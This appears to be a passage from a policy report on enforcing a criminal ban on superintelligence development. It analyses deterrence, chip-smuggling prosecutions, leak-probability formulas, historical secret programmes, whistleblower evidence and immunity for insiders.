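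Most of this evidence concerns street crime, which police prevent mainly by being visibly present. Nagin thinks better investigation afterwards probably does little to raise the risk of arrest. A colleague who might talk is, like a patrolling officer, there before the offence, but a developer can see the officer and can only guess which colleague would talk. Nagin also reports that after German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply while fraud was less affected. Findings about patrols may therefore not apply to crimes committed in offices.

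### What punishment does to corporate crime

The evidence on companies is weaker and less encouraging. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 58 studies of corporate deterrence. Among single measures, only regulatory policy, such as regular inspections, had a significant effect on companies, and that result was inconsistent. Combinations of measures consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that grades crime policies, rates corporate deterrence strategies "Ineffective". The rating relies on an earlier review by several of the same researchers and considers laws, regulatory policies and punitive sanctions separately, so it does not contradict the finding about combinations.

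The rating is harsher than the evidence justifies. The ten studies of punitive sanctions behind it compare companies at a single point in time. Firms that break the law more also attract more punishment, which can hide a deterrent effect. *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud* (Buell, 2024) also points out that nobody can observe the true rate of offending. So researchers have not shown that punishment alone deters companies. The evidence would better support a criminal ban that came with licences and inspections.

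Buell also shows that criminal charges often don't lead to prison. Sixty criminal cases over mortgage securities and the rigging of interest and currency rates led to only 13 prison sentences. More than a dozen prosecutions connected with BP, Volkswagen, General Motors and Boeing led to one such sentence. Prosecutors usually have to start with junior staff, whose documents show what they did, and jurors often see these employees as scapegoats who were just doing their job.

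In the five-step argument, if whistleblowing gives a 30 per cent chance of detection, as in the earlier illustration, and 13 cases in 60 end in prison, the overall chance of prison is 6.5 per cent. A five-year sentence then comes to an expected term of about four months. Prosecutors might do better with an AI ban, because much of Buell's explanation is that fraud is hard to separate from ordinary business. A company that trained a model without a required licence would have less room to argue. Buell also excludes frauds built around a single founder, such as Bernard Madoff's, which are easier to prosecute. A small secret laboratory might be more like those cases than like Volkswagen's.

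### Researchers, executives, companies and states

Becker's model gives quite different answers for the different people and organisations involved.

Researchers are probably the easiest people on a prohibited project to deter. They have well-paid lawful alternatives, would lose a high income if imprisoned, and receive only a small share of what the project might earn. The threat of prison is weaker if the company's lawyers have assured them that the work is legal, or if they expect a jury to blame their boss. Some may also care so much about building the system that salary hardly matters to them.

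Executives have more to gain than other employees and can more easily distance themselves from incriminating details. They are 23 per cent less likely to face prosecution than non-executives who commit similar white-collar crimes, according to research summarised by UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school. Cases against executives take more work and stronger evidence, so prosecutors choose them carefully. Still, an executive with a family and a public reputation may fear even a small chance of prison far more than a large fine that the company would pay.

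A company cannot go to prison, and fines often fail to hurt it. The law professor John Coffee writes in *Crime and the Corporation* that even record penalties seldom move the share price (Coffee, 2022). Prosecutions are also rare. American prosecutors brought fewer corporate cases in 2024 than in any earlier year on record, according to Public Citizen's *During Biden’s Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act threatens forced dissolution, which would certainly hurt, but a company may doubt that prosecutors would go through with it. They have reason to hesitate, because the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a 2002 conviction that the Supreme Court overturned three years later. A government that relies on an AI company for defence work would have even more reason.

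A state-backed laboratory faces almost no chance of punishment at home as long as its government wants the work done. Foreign charges may stop its scientists from travelling, but the scientists can avoid arrest by staying in the country. Some may face worse treatment for refusing to take part than for breaking an international ban. A criminal statute therefore deters these laboratories very little unless other governments can put pressure on the state.

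### A prize larger than any penalty

The model runs into trouble with a developer who expects superintelligence to bring so much money or power that nobody could punish its owner afterwards. Let q be the chance that the authorities stop the project before it succeeds, F the weight of the punishment, and G the value of success to the developer. If punishment is impossible after success, the threat deters only when q × F is greater than (1 − q) × G, or in other words when:

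q > G / (G + F)

If the gain from success is a quarter of the loss from punishment, a 20 per cent chance of being stopped is enough to deter a developer. If the gain is a hundred times the loss, the chance has to exceed 99 per cent. Doubling the punishment would lower that figure only to 98 per cent, and no sentence a court can impose is severe enough to solve this problem.

Deterrence is less hopeless because the project may fail for technical reasons and because the chance that it has been discovered grows the longer it runs. A sensible developer will allow for technical failure. If the project has only a 1 per cent chance of working, a prize worth a hundred times the punishment has an expected value equal to the punishment, and a 50 per cent chance of being stopped is enough to deter the developer. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure each month, the authorities have a 46 per cent chance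 of finding the project within a year and a 71 per cent chance within two. Restricting access to chips therefore helps both by making success less likely and by giving people longer to report the work.

The leader also needs technicians, chip dealers and bankers, who may face the same prison terms without any prospect of ruling the world. Threatening them may be more useful than threatening the leader, although automation would leave fewer of them to threaten. If supporters of a ban are right that nobody can control a superintelligence, building one would not let the leader rule the world either, but this helps deterrence only if the leader believes it.

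### The developer who expects a rival to go first

Other developers may not want superintelligence. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed superintelligence would arrive even without him. They describe developers who share such fears as facing a collective action problem, in which each would prefer everyone to stop but sees little point in stopping alone.

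In Becker's terms, a rival can make obeying the law less attractive. A developer might consider a reckless rival's victory as bad as ten years in prison, and think that joining the race would halve the chance of it. If the rival would otherwise be sure to win, joining is worth five years in prison to the developer, so an expected penalty of one year would not deter it. That penalty would be enough if the developer thought the rival had less than a 20 per cent chance of winning if it stayed out, because joining would then be worth less than one year.

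A ban can change both sides of this calculation, but only if it binds the rival too. Two American companies under the same law can each be somewhat reassured that the threat of prison will restrain the other, but American prosecutors can't provide that reassurance about a laboratory in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that without wider enforcement, even an agreement between the United States and China would last only a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. The need to bind foreign rivals is the best reason to treat domestic criminal law as one part of an international agreement. Someone who breaks the ban because they distrust a rival may respond better to proof that the rival has stopped than to a longer prison sentence.

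### Smuggled chips, the nearest real test

No one has yet enforced a superintelligence ban, but the United States does prosecute people who smuggle advanced AI chips to China. Violating its export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts eleven people charged in four cases since November 2025. The cases follow nearly the same pattern, in which a front company buys the hardware, false papers hide the real customer, and the goods travel through Southeast Asia.

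| Case | Charges announced | Alleged sums | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | $3.89 million in payments from China | Four people charged |
| Hao Global, Texas | December 2025 | $160 million in chips exported or meant for export | Company and owner pleaded guilty; two other men arrested |
| Super Micro staff and a contractor | March 2026 | $2.5 billion in servers sold to an intermediary, $510 million of which went on to China | Contractor pleaded guilty; co-founder denies the charges |
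| Earthmade Computer, California | October 2026 | $300 million in servers | Chief executive arrested |

The sums measure different things, so adding them would be misleading. In another case, prosecutors have charged three people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips to ship through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

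Prison sentences are harder to find than charges. Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, faced up to ten years and was due for sentencing in February 2026, according to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. An older case gives some idea of what a court might impose. An engineer received 63 months for his part in a scheme to export chips with military uses to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electrical Engineer Sentenced to More Than Five Years in Prison*. His sentence was about a quarter of the 20-year maximum.

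The Super Micro case is the most instructive for an AI ban. The scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), and prosecutors brought charges about 29 months later, in March 2026. The indictment alleges that the contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, helped set up dummy servers to deceive a government inspector after the real ones had gone to China. A court can still punish a smuggler after a delay like that, but a secret laboratory could have finished several training runs in the same time.

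Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which says the case had no impact on its business. The company fired several employees and maintained that senior management knew nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*. The accused co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, had joined its board in 2023. He denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

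Smuggling has continued despite the arrests. Dent (2026) writes in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that American officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. Nobody knows how many chips get through, so nobody can calculate a smuggler's chance of being caught. Nor can anyone count the dealers who turned down an order out of fear. The cases do show that some people will risk a maximum sentence of 20 years when hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake.

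The US government has also made the rule it is enforcing less clear. On the day the Justice Department announced the Hao Global case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China (The Wire China, 2026). Hsu had dealt in H200s. An unlicensed sale remains a crime, but it is harder to regard the buyer as dangerous when the government is approving sales of the same product.

### Respectability and flight

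Supporters of a ban can argue that most of its effect would occur outside the courts. Before accepting a job, most researchers ask whether the work is legal and what their colleagues would think of it, rather than calculating their chance of conviction. Once superintelligence research is a crime, a university will not host it, a pension fund will not pay for it, and a cloud provider's lawyers will turn the customer away. A project that loses all of these has to find money and staff, without advertising, among people willing to break the law.

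Biology offers some support. In 1974 a group of American scientists called for a voluntary pause on certain genetic engineering experiments, and the following year a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. In 2012 influenza researchers suspended, for about a year, experiments on how easily the H5N1 virus could spread between mammals. Nobody needed to threaten prison in either case. But the restrictions were narrow and applied to small communities of mostly academic scientists, with far less money at stake than in AI. They were also incomplete, since Soviet scientists carried on with genetic engineering during the American pause.

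Critics reply that banned work goes abroad or underground, and their best example is encryption. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but in the early 1990s the programmer Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP free on the internet. American companies still had to sell weakened products to foreign customers. The government gave up most of the restrictions in 2000. A better training algorithm could spread the way PGP did. Large training runs are easier to contain because they also need hardware.

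Hardware can move too. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), which describes a CBS News investigation, reports that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States have bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department has responded by requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for some American businesses, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). When a new rule makes one route harder, smugglers have a reason to look for another.

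Policing research is more encouraging for supporters of a ban. Most of the studies of extra patrols in high-crime areas found that crime fell, and Nagin reports no evidence that much of it moved to the surrounding streets, where it sometimes fell too. But leading AI researchers may have more reason to move than street robbers do, because a foreign government might offer them a visa and a data centre. Displacement is therefore a serious risk if only one country bans the work, but a smaller one if most countries with chips and researchers do, because researchers would have fewer places to go.

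Even partial displacement can be worthwhile if the project that moves is slower and poorer than the one it replaces. But the relocated project may also be less careful, since cautious researchers are the most likely to leave. Their departure would also make detection harder, because the people a ban frightens away are often those who would have been uneasy enough to report the project, while those who remain have already decided that they can live with breaking the law.

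## Insiders as a means of detection

A ban may drive the most uneasy researchers out of a secret project, but the project still needs other people, and any of them might talk. The chance that somebody does depends on how many people understand what the project is and how willing each is to speak. The authorities then have to decide whether to believe what they hear.

### How many people would know

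Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributor lists that six developers had published with their models, which ranged from 168 names for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. They then rounded the total of 2,708 up generously to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little for their staff to be counted this way. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier work. David Luan, who then ran an Amazon research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

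Those figures describe the whole industry. For individual models, Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 85 of them "core", and 1,254 contributors to Google's Gemini, 712 of them core. Developers define "contributor" and "core" differently, and a lawful company has good reason to credit many people. But a company committing a crime would involve as few researchers as it could.

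People other than researchers can also be witnesses. Baker's group lists the kinds of employees who would have information about different violations, and the list is longer when the violator has more to hide.

| Violation | People likely to know something |
|---|---|
| Lying about how a declared model was trained | Researchers and engineers on the model; managers and officials who ordered the lie; specialists who defeat the monitoring equipment |
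| Secretly using a known data centre | All of these, plus the people who run the data centre |
| Building a hidden data centre | All of these, plus builders, maintenance workers and guards; suppliers of chips and power; finance, procurement and legal staff |

Attempts to evade monitoring can also create potential witnesses. A data centre on the sea bed would be invisible to satellites, but only a few companies know how to build one, and their employees could report it. Spreading a training run over many small clusters makes the chips harder for inspectors to find, but requires more accomplices. A violator would probably need experts in hardware security to tamper with monitoring devices. One academic told Baker's group that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in that field, counting graduate students. An inspectorate could get to know most of the leading ones and ask them directly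 about any tampering.

Many of these witnesses would know only part of what is happening. A supplier may see an unusually large order for cooling equipment without knowing its purpose, and companies can limit what their own staff know. Far more people could therefore provide a clue than could confidently report a crime.

Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that it would notice a handful of people pursuing a different approach to AI on ordinary hardware.

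Automation could also reduce the number of people on larger projects, although Baker's group expects some to remain as leaders, overseers and data-centre workers even if AI systems do all the engineering. The group also suggests requiring developers to train those systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A violator could remove this training, but whoever did the work could disclose it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider the related idea of AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024's systems after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

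### A formula for how long secrets last

The best-known attempt to calculate the chance of a leak comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. The physicist David Robert Grimes wanted to show that hoaxes on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon fall apart. His formula, for a group whose size stays the same, is:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L is the chance of at least one leak within t years, N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that any one of them gives it away in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that all N keep the secret for a year is (1 − p)^N, and φ is the chance that at least one of them gives it away. Grimes treats φ as the average number of leaks per year. If leaks occur at random and independently, the chance of none in t years is e^(−tφ).

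To estimate p, he used three secrets that came out:

- PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013;
- the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated long after penicillin was known to cure it;
- unsound forensic work at the FBI, the American federal police.

Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent, and solved the formula for p. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 over six years, which gives a leak rate of 4.09 × 10^-6, or about 4 in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee study, with 6,700 people over 25 years, gives almost the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives 2.45 × 10^-4, about 60 times as high. He used the lowest figure when testing conspiracy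 theories, to give the supposed conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

Applied to a secret AI project that lasts five years, his formula gives very different answers depending on which case supplies the leak rate.

| Leak rate per person per year | 150 insiders | 5,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 4.09 × 10^-6 (NSA) | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| 2.45 × 10^-4 (FBI) | 16.5% | 97% |

The earlier illustration of the five-step argument assumed a 60 per cent chance that somebody would report a project. For a five-year project, that chance would require about 830 insiders at the FBI rate and nearly 50,000 at the NSA rate. Shorter projects are less likely to leak. If 150 people complete a forbidden training run in six months, the chance of a leak is under 2 per cent even at the higher FBI rate.

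### Why nobody knows the leak rate

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) that Grimes could only use secrets that were exposed, since nobody can count the secrets that people have kept. A sample of exposed secrets will tend to make leaks look more common than they are. Grimes concedes that this is possible.

A second error has the opposite effect, making Grimes's estimate of the leak rate too low. Most of the NSA's 30,000 employees probably knew nothing about PRISM, as Grimes says. If only 1,000 knew, the leak rate among them was 30 times his estimate, and the chance of a leak within five years among 150 insiders rises from 0.3 per cent to about 9 per cent. Grimes thinks this second error outweighs the first. He may be right, but three such different cases are not enough to establish it.

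Hagen also takes up a criticism by the philosopher M Dentith, who noticed that none of the three whistleblowers had conspired in what they exposed. Frederic Whitehurst had not joined in the fraud he revealed at the FBI laboratory. Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the health service and objected to it. Their cases are therefore poor evidence about whether a guilty engineer would confess, but better evidence about the technician or accountant who comes across a crime without taking part.

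The assumption of independence is at least as doubtful. Colleagues on a secret project share a boss, a set of lawyers and often a belief in the work, so when one keeps quiet, the others tend to as well. Suppose that each of 50 people has, on average, a 5 per cent chance of talking in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks is 92 per cent. Suppose instead that in half of all projects each person has a 10 per cent chance, and in the other half the leader has picked only loyalists who will never talk. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance of a leak from a project chosen at random falls to just under 50 per cent. Colleagues' influence on each other can also help detection, because one person who speaks up may give others the courage to follow.

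Grimes also assumes that a single leak would end a conspiracy, but his own examples suggest otherwise. Whitehurst sent his superiors several hundred letters between 1992 and 1997 before the scandal broke, and the Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals. Hagen adds that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. A company that has already trained a forbidden model and copied it somewhere safe may not care much if the story comes out the following year.

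The equations also needed correcting. Readers were criticising them on the journal's website within days, according to PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016). In a *Correction* that March (Grimes, 2016), Grimes acknowledged that his formula holds only if the number of people stays constant. For a changing group, φ has to be added up over the whole period. If automation halved a staff of 5,000 every year, the corrected formula would give a 2.8 per cent chance of a leak over five years at the NSA rate, compared with 9.6 per cent for a constant staff. That calculation excludes former staff, who still know the secret and may feel freer to talk once they have another job.

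However, *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022) points out that arguments of this kind cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit anyone else.

### Biopreparat, the Manhattan Project and the gene-edited babies

The Soviet biological weapons programme is probably the closest historical parallel to a large, state-run violation of an AI ban. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in the early 1970s and at about the same time set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise while developing weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. According to its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, it employed roughly 30,000 people at its peak, though many of them did not know its full purpose.

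Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, was the first senior insider to reveal the programme to the West. He defected to Britain during a trip to France in 1989, when the programme had been running for about 16 years. The British and American governments confronted the Soviet government, and their experts visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts denied everything. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and provided many of the missing details. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

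Biopreparat had one defection among 30,000 people in 16 years, or about 2 per million people per year, which is half of Grimes's lowest rate. With that lowest rate, his formula gives an 84 per cent chance of a leak by 1989. With the FBI rate, it gives a 99 per cent chance of a leak within the first five years, but no such leak occurred. People who risk severe punishment by their own state evidently talk less than FBI scientists do. Confirmation can also be slow, as about two and a half years passed between Pasechnik's defection and Yeltsin's admission.

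The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its height in 1944. Its director, General Leslie Groves, arranged the work so that most of them knew only their own task. The public learned of the project when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Soviet intelligence had known about it for years from insiders such as the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. A Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, had also noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that the research had become secret.

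Grimes's formula gives a 70 per cent chance of a leak over three years for a group of this size. Whether the secret leaked depends on who had to find out, since the Soviet government learned of the project but the American public did not. The project was lawful and most of its staff believed in the war effort, so they had less reason to speak out than people who know they are breaking a law. Even staff with serious doubts did not voice them outside the project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, once he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, and did not tell the public why. An engineer on a secret AI project could likewise quit on principle without reporting the project to the regulator.

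He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment involved a much smaller group. Several American scientists knew or strongly suspected what he was planning. His former adviser at Rice University, Michael Deem, reportedly took part. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the resulting pregnancy by email months before the birth, objected, and asked not to be kept informed. Others advised He against the experiment or told him to get ethical approval. None of them alerted the public or stopped him. The experiment became public in November 2018, after the twins were born, when a journalist found He's entry in a Chinese register of clinical trials.

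Most of these scientists disapproved, and they were not afraid of prison. But they were outside China, could not be sure He Jiankui would go through with it, and had neither a specific crime to report nor an obvious authority to tell. Their disapproval led only to private advice, which suggests that a clear prohibition and a known place to report matter a great deal. In 2021 an expert committee of the World Health Organization recommended a confidential way to report such research.

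### What AI employees have been willing to say

AI employees have been unusually outspoken by these standards. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the main stage in building a large model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his post, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market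 Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

In November, Axios reported similar worries among people who had not made them public. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources told Axios that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Many employees reportedly doubted that their companies could ever safely release their strongest internal models.

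If 24 of the industry's 5,000 technical staff spoke to a reporter in one year, the leak rate would be about 0.5 per cent, roughly 20 times the FBI rate and more than 1,000 times the NSA rate. At that rate, Grimes's formula gives a 92 per cent chance that even a group of 150 would leak within five years. This calculation may overstate the rate, since some of the sources may not have been technical staff. Still, it suggests that the NSA rate is far too low an estimate for AI companies as they are now.

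The higher figure cannot be carried over to a criminal project. Coxon was criticising work that both companies pursue openly, and telling a journalist that a model seems unsafe is much less dangerous than handing over proof of a crime one took part in. Hubinger could agree with Coxon under his own name because his employer tolerated it. The leader of a secret project would avoid hiring people like either of them. Their example is more useful for understanding the period just after a ban takes effect, when a company that wanted to continue in secret would have to rely on its existing staff. Many of them would be worried, and some would already know a journalist.

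Resignations can hinder detection, because a researcher who leaves before the forbidden work begins can warn about the company's intentions but cannot testify to what it did next. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors track where people who once did restricted research now work. Inspectors who noticed an unexplained cluster of departures from one company, or of arrivals at another, would at least know whom to interview.

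### How much one report proves

Suppose an inspectorate watches 1,000 organisations that could run a secret project, and 2 per cent of them, or 20, are doing so. Suppose somebody reports 40 per cent of the guilty organisations and, through error or malice, 2 per cent of the innocent ones. A guilty organisation is then 20 times as likely to be reported as an innocent one. The inspectorate would receive 8 true reports and about 20 false ones, so a single report raises the chance that an organisation is guilty from 2 to 29 per cent.

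The same calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not:

odds after the report = odds before × how many times likelier the report is if the project exists

Before any report, the odds of guilt are 2 to 98, or about 0.02. One report multiplies them by 20, to about 0.41, which is a 29 per cent chance of guilt. A second, independent report of the same quality multiplies the odds by 20 again, to about 8.2, or an 89 per cent chance.

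The second report is worth that much only if it is independent. Two engineers who heard the same rumour may both report it in good faith. If the second report is only twice as likely when the project exists as when it does not, because the rumour would have prompted it in either case, the chance of guilt rises from 29 per cent to just 45 per cent. An investigator's first task is often to find out where each person got their information.

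An inspectorate that receives no reports cannot conclude that there is nothing to find. In this example, nobody reports 12 of the 20 guilty organisations. An unreported organisation still has a 1.2 per cent chance of being guilty, compared with 2 per cent at the start.

The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often AI employees would report falsely, but the result depends heavily on that rate. If a vague law led people to report 10 per cent of innocent organisations rather than 2 per cent, the inspectorate would receive 98 false reports and the same 8 true ones. An organisation with a single report against it would then have only a 7.5 per cent chance of being guilty. The drafting problems with traits that "could lead to" superintelligence would therefore hamper investigators well before any case reached court.

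### Mistakes and malice

Most false reports would probably be honest mistakes. An engineer may see a large training run that her manager refuses to discuss and assume it is prohibited, when the company is only protecting a trade secret. She may misjudge the training compute, or not know that a regulator has approved the work. Investigators can correct these errors fairly easily if they can see the permits and chip records.

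Malicious reports are harder to deal with. A dismissed employee may want revenge, and a competitor may want inspectors to disrupt a rival's work. A foreign government could plant an accusation, hoping an inspection will expose valuable code. Paying for reports can tempt people to invent them, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after investigators independently confirm the allegation.

False accusations can also use up the inspections needed to check true ones. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of suspected sites) a year. A government could try to protect a secret site by arranging for many plausible tips about harmless ones. The draft protects only people who report in good faith and with credible information, but inspectors may not be able to tell whether someone meets that test until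 they have investigated the tip.

The best defence is to ask for details that a false accuser would have trouble inventing. A vague accusation such as "They are building something illegal" is nearly as easy to make against an innocent company as against a guilty one. Investigators can check a report that gives the building, the date the run started and the number of chips. If those details are right, the report deserves far more weight than the factor of 20 in the example.

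### Corroboration

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, the last three of which involve personnel. The first three use security features inside AI chips, network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power consumption. The last three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself if a government implemented it fully. The first three will probably remain easy to evade until engineers have done much more research, so governments would have to rely on the last three at first.

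Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective", whereas Baker's group calls their effectiveness unclear. The history of Biopreparat supports the more cautious view, at least where a state is the violator. Technical and human methods are stronger in combination, because employees can reveal tampering with the equipment and the equipment can confirm what employees say.

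Chip records are the most direct check on a report about training. Suppose an engineer says that her company ran a banned training job in March on a cluster of 10,000 chips. Those chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours if they run continuously for 30 days. If the company's declared jobs account for only 5 million, investigators can ask what happened to the other 2.2 million. The chips may have been idle, but power records should show that. If such a gap is ten times as likely when the project exists as when it does not, finding one raises the chance of guilt after one report from 29 per cent to 80 per cent. A clean record lowers that chance, but only if the suspect cluster was monitored. A hidden cluster leaves no such record, and investigators would have to rely on purchase orders, electricity supply and the memories of the people who built it.

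Interviews can get information from people who would never volunteer it. Baker's group proposes that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, where the company cannot listen in. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had a lot to say. Employees could also check the parts of the company's declarations that concern their own work. Someone unaware of any crime might still notice that a declaration lists the wrong training data or leaves out a month of experiments. If the company sent impostors in place of its engineers, each impostor would be another person who might reveal the deception.

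People can agree to lie in interviews. A group finds it hard to keep a false story consistent when its members are questioned separately, but a small team with good lawyers may manage it. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend research into better lie detectors because governments could easily abuse them.

Governments could also place outsiders inside companies permanently. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China provide embedded auditors for selected high-risk organisations. They point out that the American nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

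Two AI companies voluntarily began something similar in 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, an evaluation nonprofit, access much like that of its own employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

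Evaluators like these know the company's systems, so they could quickly judge whether an allegation makes sense. They do not depend on the company for promotion, and an employee may find it easier to confide in someone on site than to contact a government office. But they are few, they are there by invitation, and a company that hides a project will keep it outside their agreed scope. They can help establish whether a known laboratory is obeying a ban, but they cannot help find a secret one, because it will not have invited them.

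When the evidence is unclear, the authorities need options short of prosecution. Baker's group describes a series of steps, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation and then more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that a company switch off some or all of its AI chips while they investigate. A 29 per cent chance of guilt is far too low to convict anyone, but it may justify an urgent visit, and perhaps a pause of a few days if the suspected model is dangerous enough. Pauses are expensive for an innocent company, so an inspectorate that ordered one after every anonymous tip would soon lose political support. But if it waited for proof beyond reasonable doubt, the training run could easily finish before inspectors arrived.

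## Immunity and rewards for insiders who report

The people who do most of the work on a secret AI project usually know the most about it, and a criminal ban may make them guilty too. An engineer who wrote the training code can explain it to investigators better than anyone else, but doing so may mean confessing to a crime. Longer prison sentences give her more reason to refuse the work, but also more reason to keep quiet if she has already done some of it.

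Governments can ease this difficulty by promising immunity to participants who report, paying for reports, or both. Competition authorities have decades of experience granting immunity to members of price-fixing cartels, and American agencies have long paid people who expose fraud.

### An insider's choice

Suppose the engineer is deciding whether to report her employer, and measures everything that might happen to her in years of salary. Her decision depends on six quantities:

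- g, what she gains by staying in the job and saying nothing;
- c, the cost of retaliation if she reports;
- r, the reward for reporting;
- F, the penalty if a court convicts her;
- q, the chance that she suffers that penalty if she stays silent;
- h, the chance that she suffers it after reporting.

Silence is worth g − qF to her, and reporting is worth r − c − hF. Reporting is therefore the better choice when:

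(q − h)F > g + c − r

If g is 3, c is 4, F is 20 and there is no reward, an insider with full immunity (h = 0) does better by reporting once q exceeds 7/20, or 35 per cent. Other policies change that threshold.

| Policy | Chance of punishment above which reporting pays |
|---|---|
| Immunity only | 35% |
| Immunity and a reward of 2 | 25% |
| Immunity, with the cost of retaliation cut from 4 to 1 | 20% |
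| Immunity, with the penalty doubled to 40 | 17.5% |
| No immunity (h equals q) | Reporting never pays |

Protection from retaliation lowers the threshold more than the reward does here only because it is worth three years' salary to the insider, while the reward is worth two. Each year's salary, from either one, lowers the threshold by five percentage points.

Without immunity, she may be as likely to go to prison after reporting as after staying silent. In that case q − h is zero, the penalty doesn't affect her decision, and only a reward of more than seven years' salary would persuade her. Reporting may even raise her chance of punishment, because a confession is excellent evidence, and a harsher penalty would then make her less likely to report. If silence carries a 10 per cent chance of punishment and reporting a 30 per cent chance, she needs a reward of more than 11 years' salary when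 the penalty is 20, and more than 15 when it is 40.

Immunity gives an insider little reason to report if she thinks nobody will catch her. At the 6.5 per cent overall chance of prison worked out earlier, the reward would have to exceed 5.7 years' salary even with full immunity. Leniency therefore depends on investigators being able to find some projects without a confession.

An innocent witness, such as a technician who did not know what the chips he replaced were computing, faces no penalty, so neither a longer sentence nor immunity gives him a reason to talk. He compares the reward with the harm from retaliation and the value of his job. Conscience can also lead either the technician or the engineer to report. If the engineer hates the project so much that staying is worth nothing to her, her threshold under immunity falls from 35 to 20 per cent.

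### The race to confess

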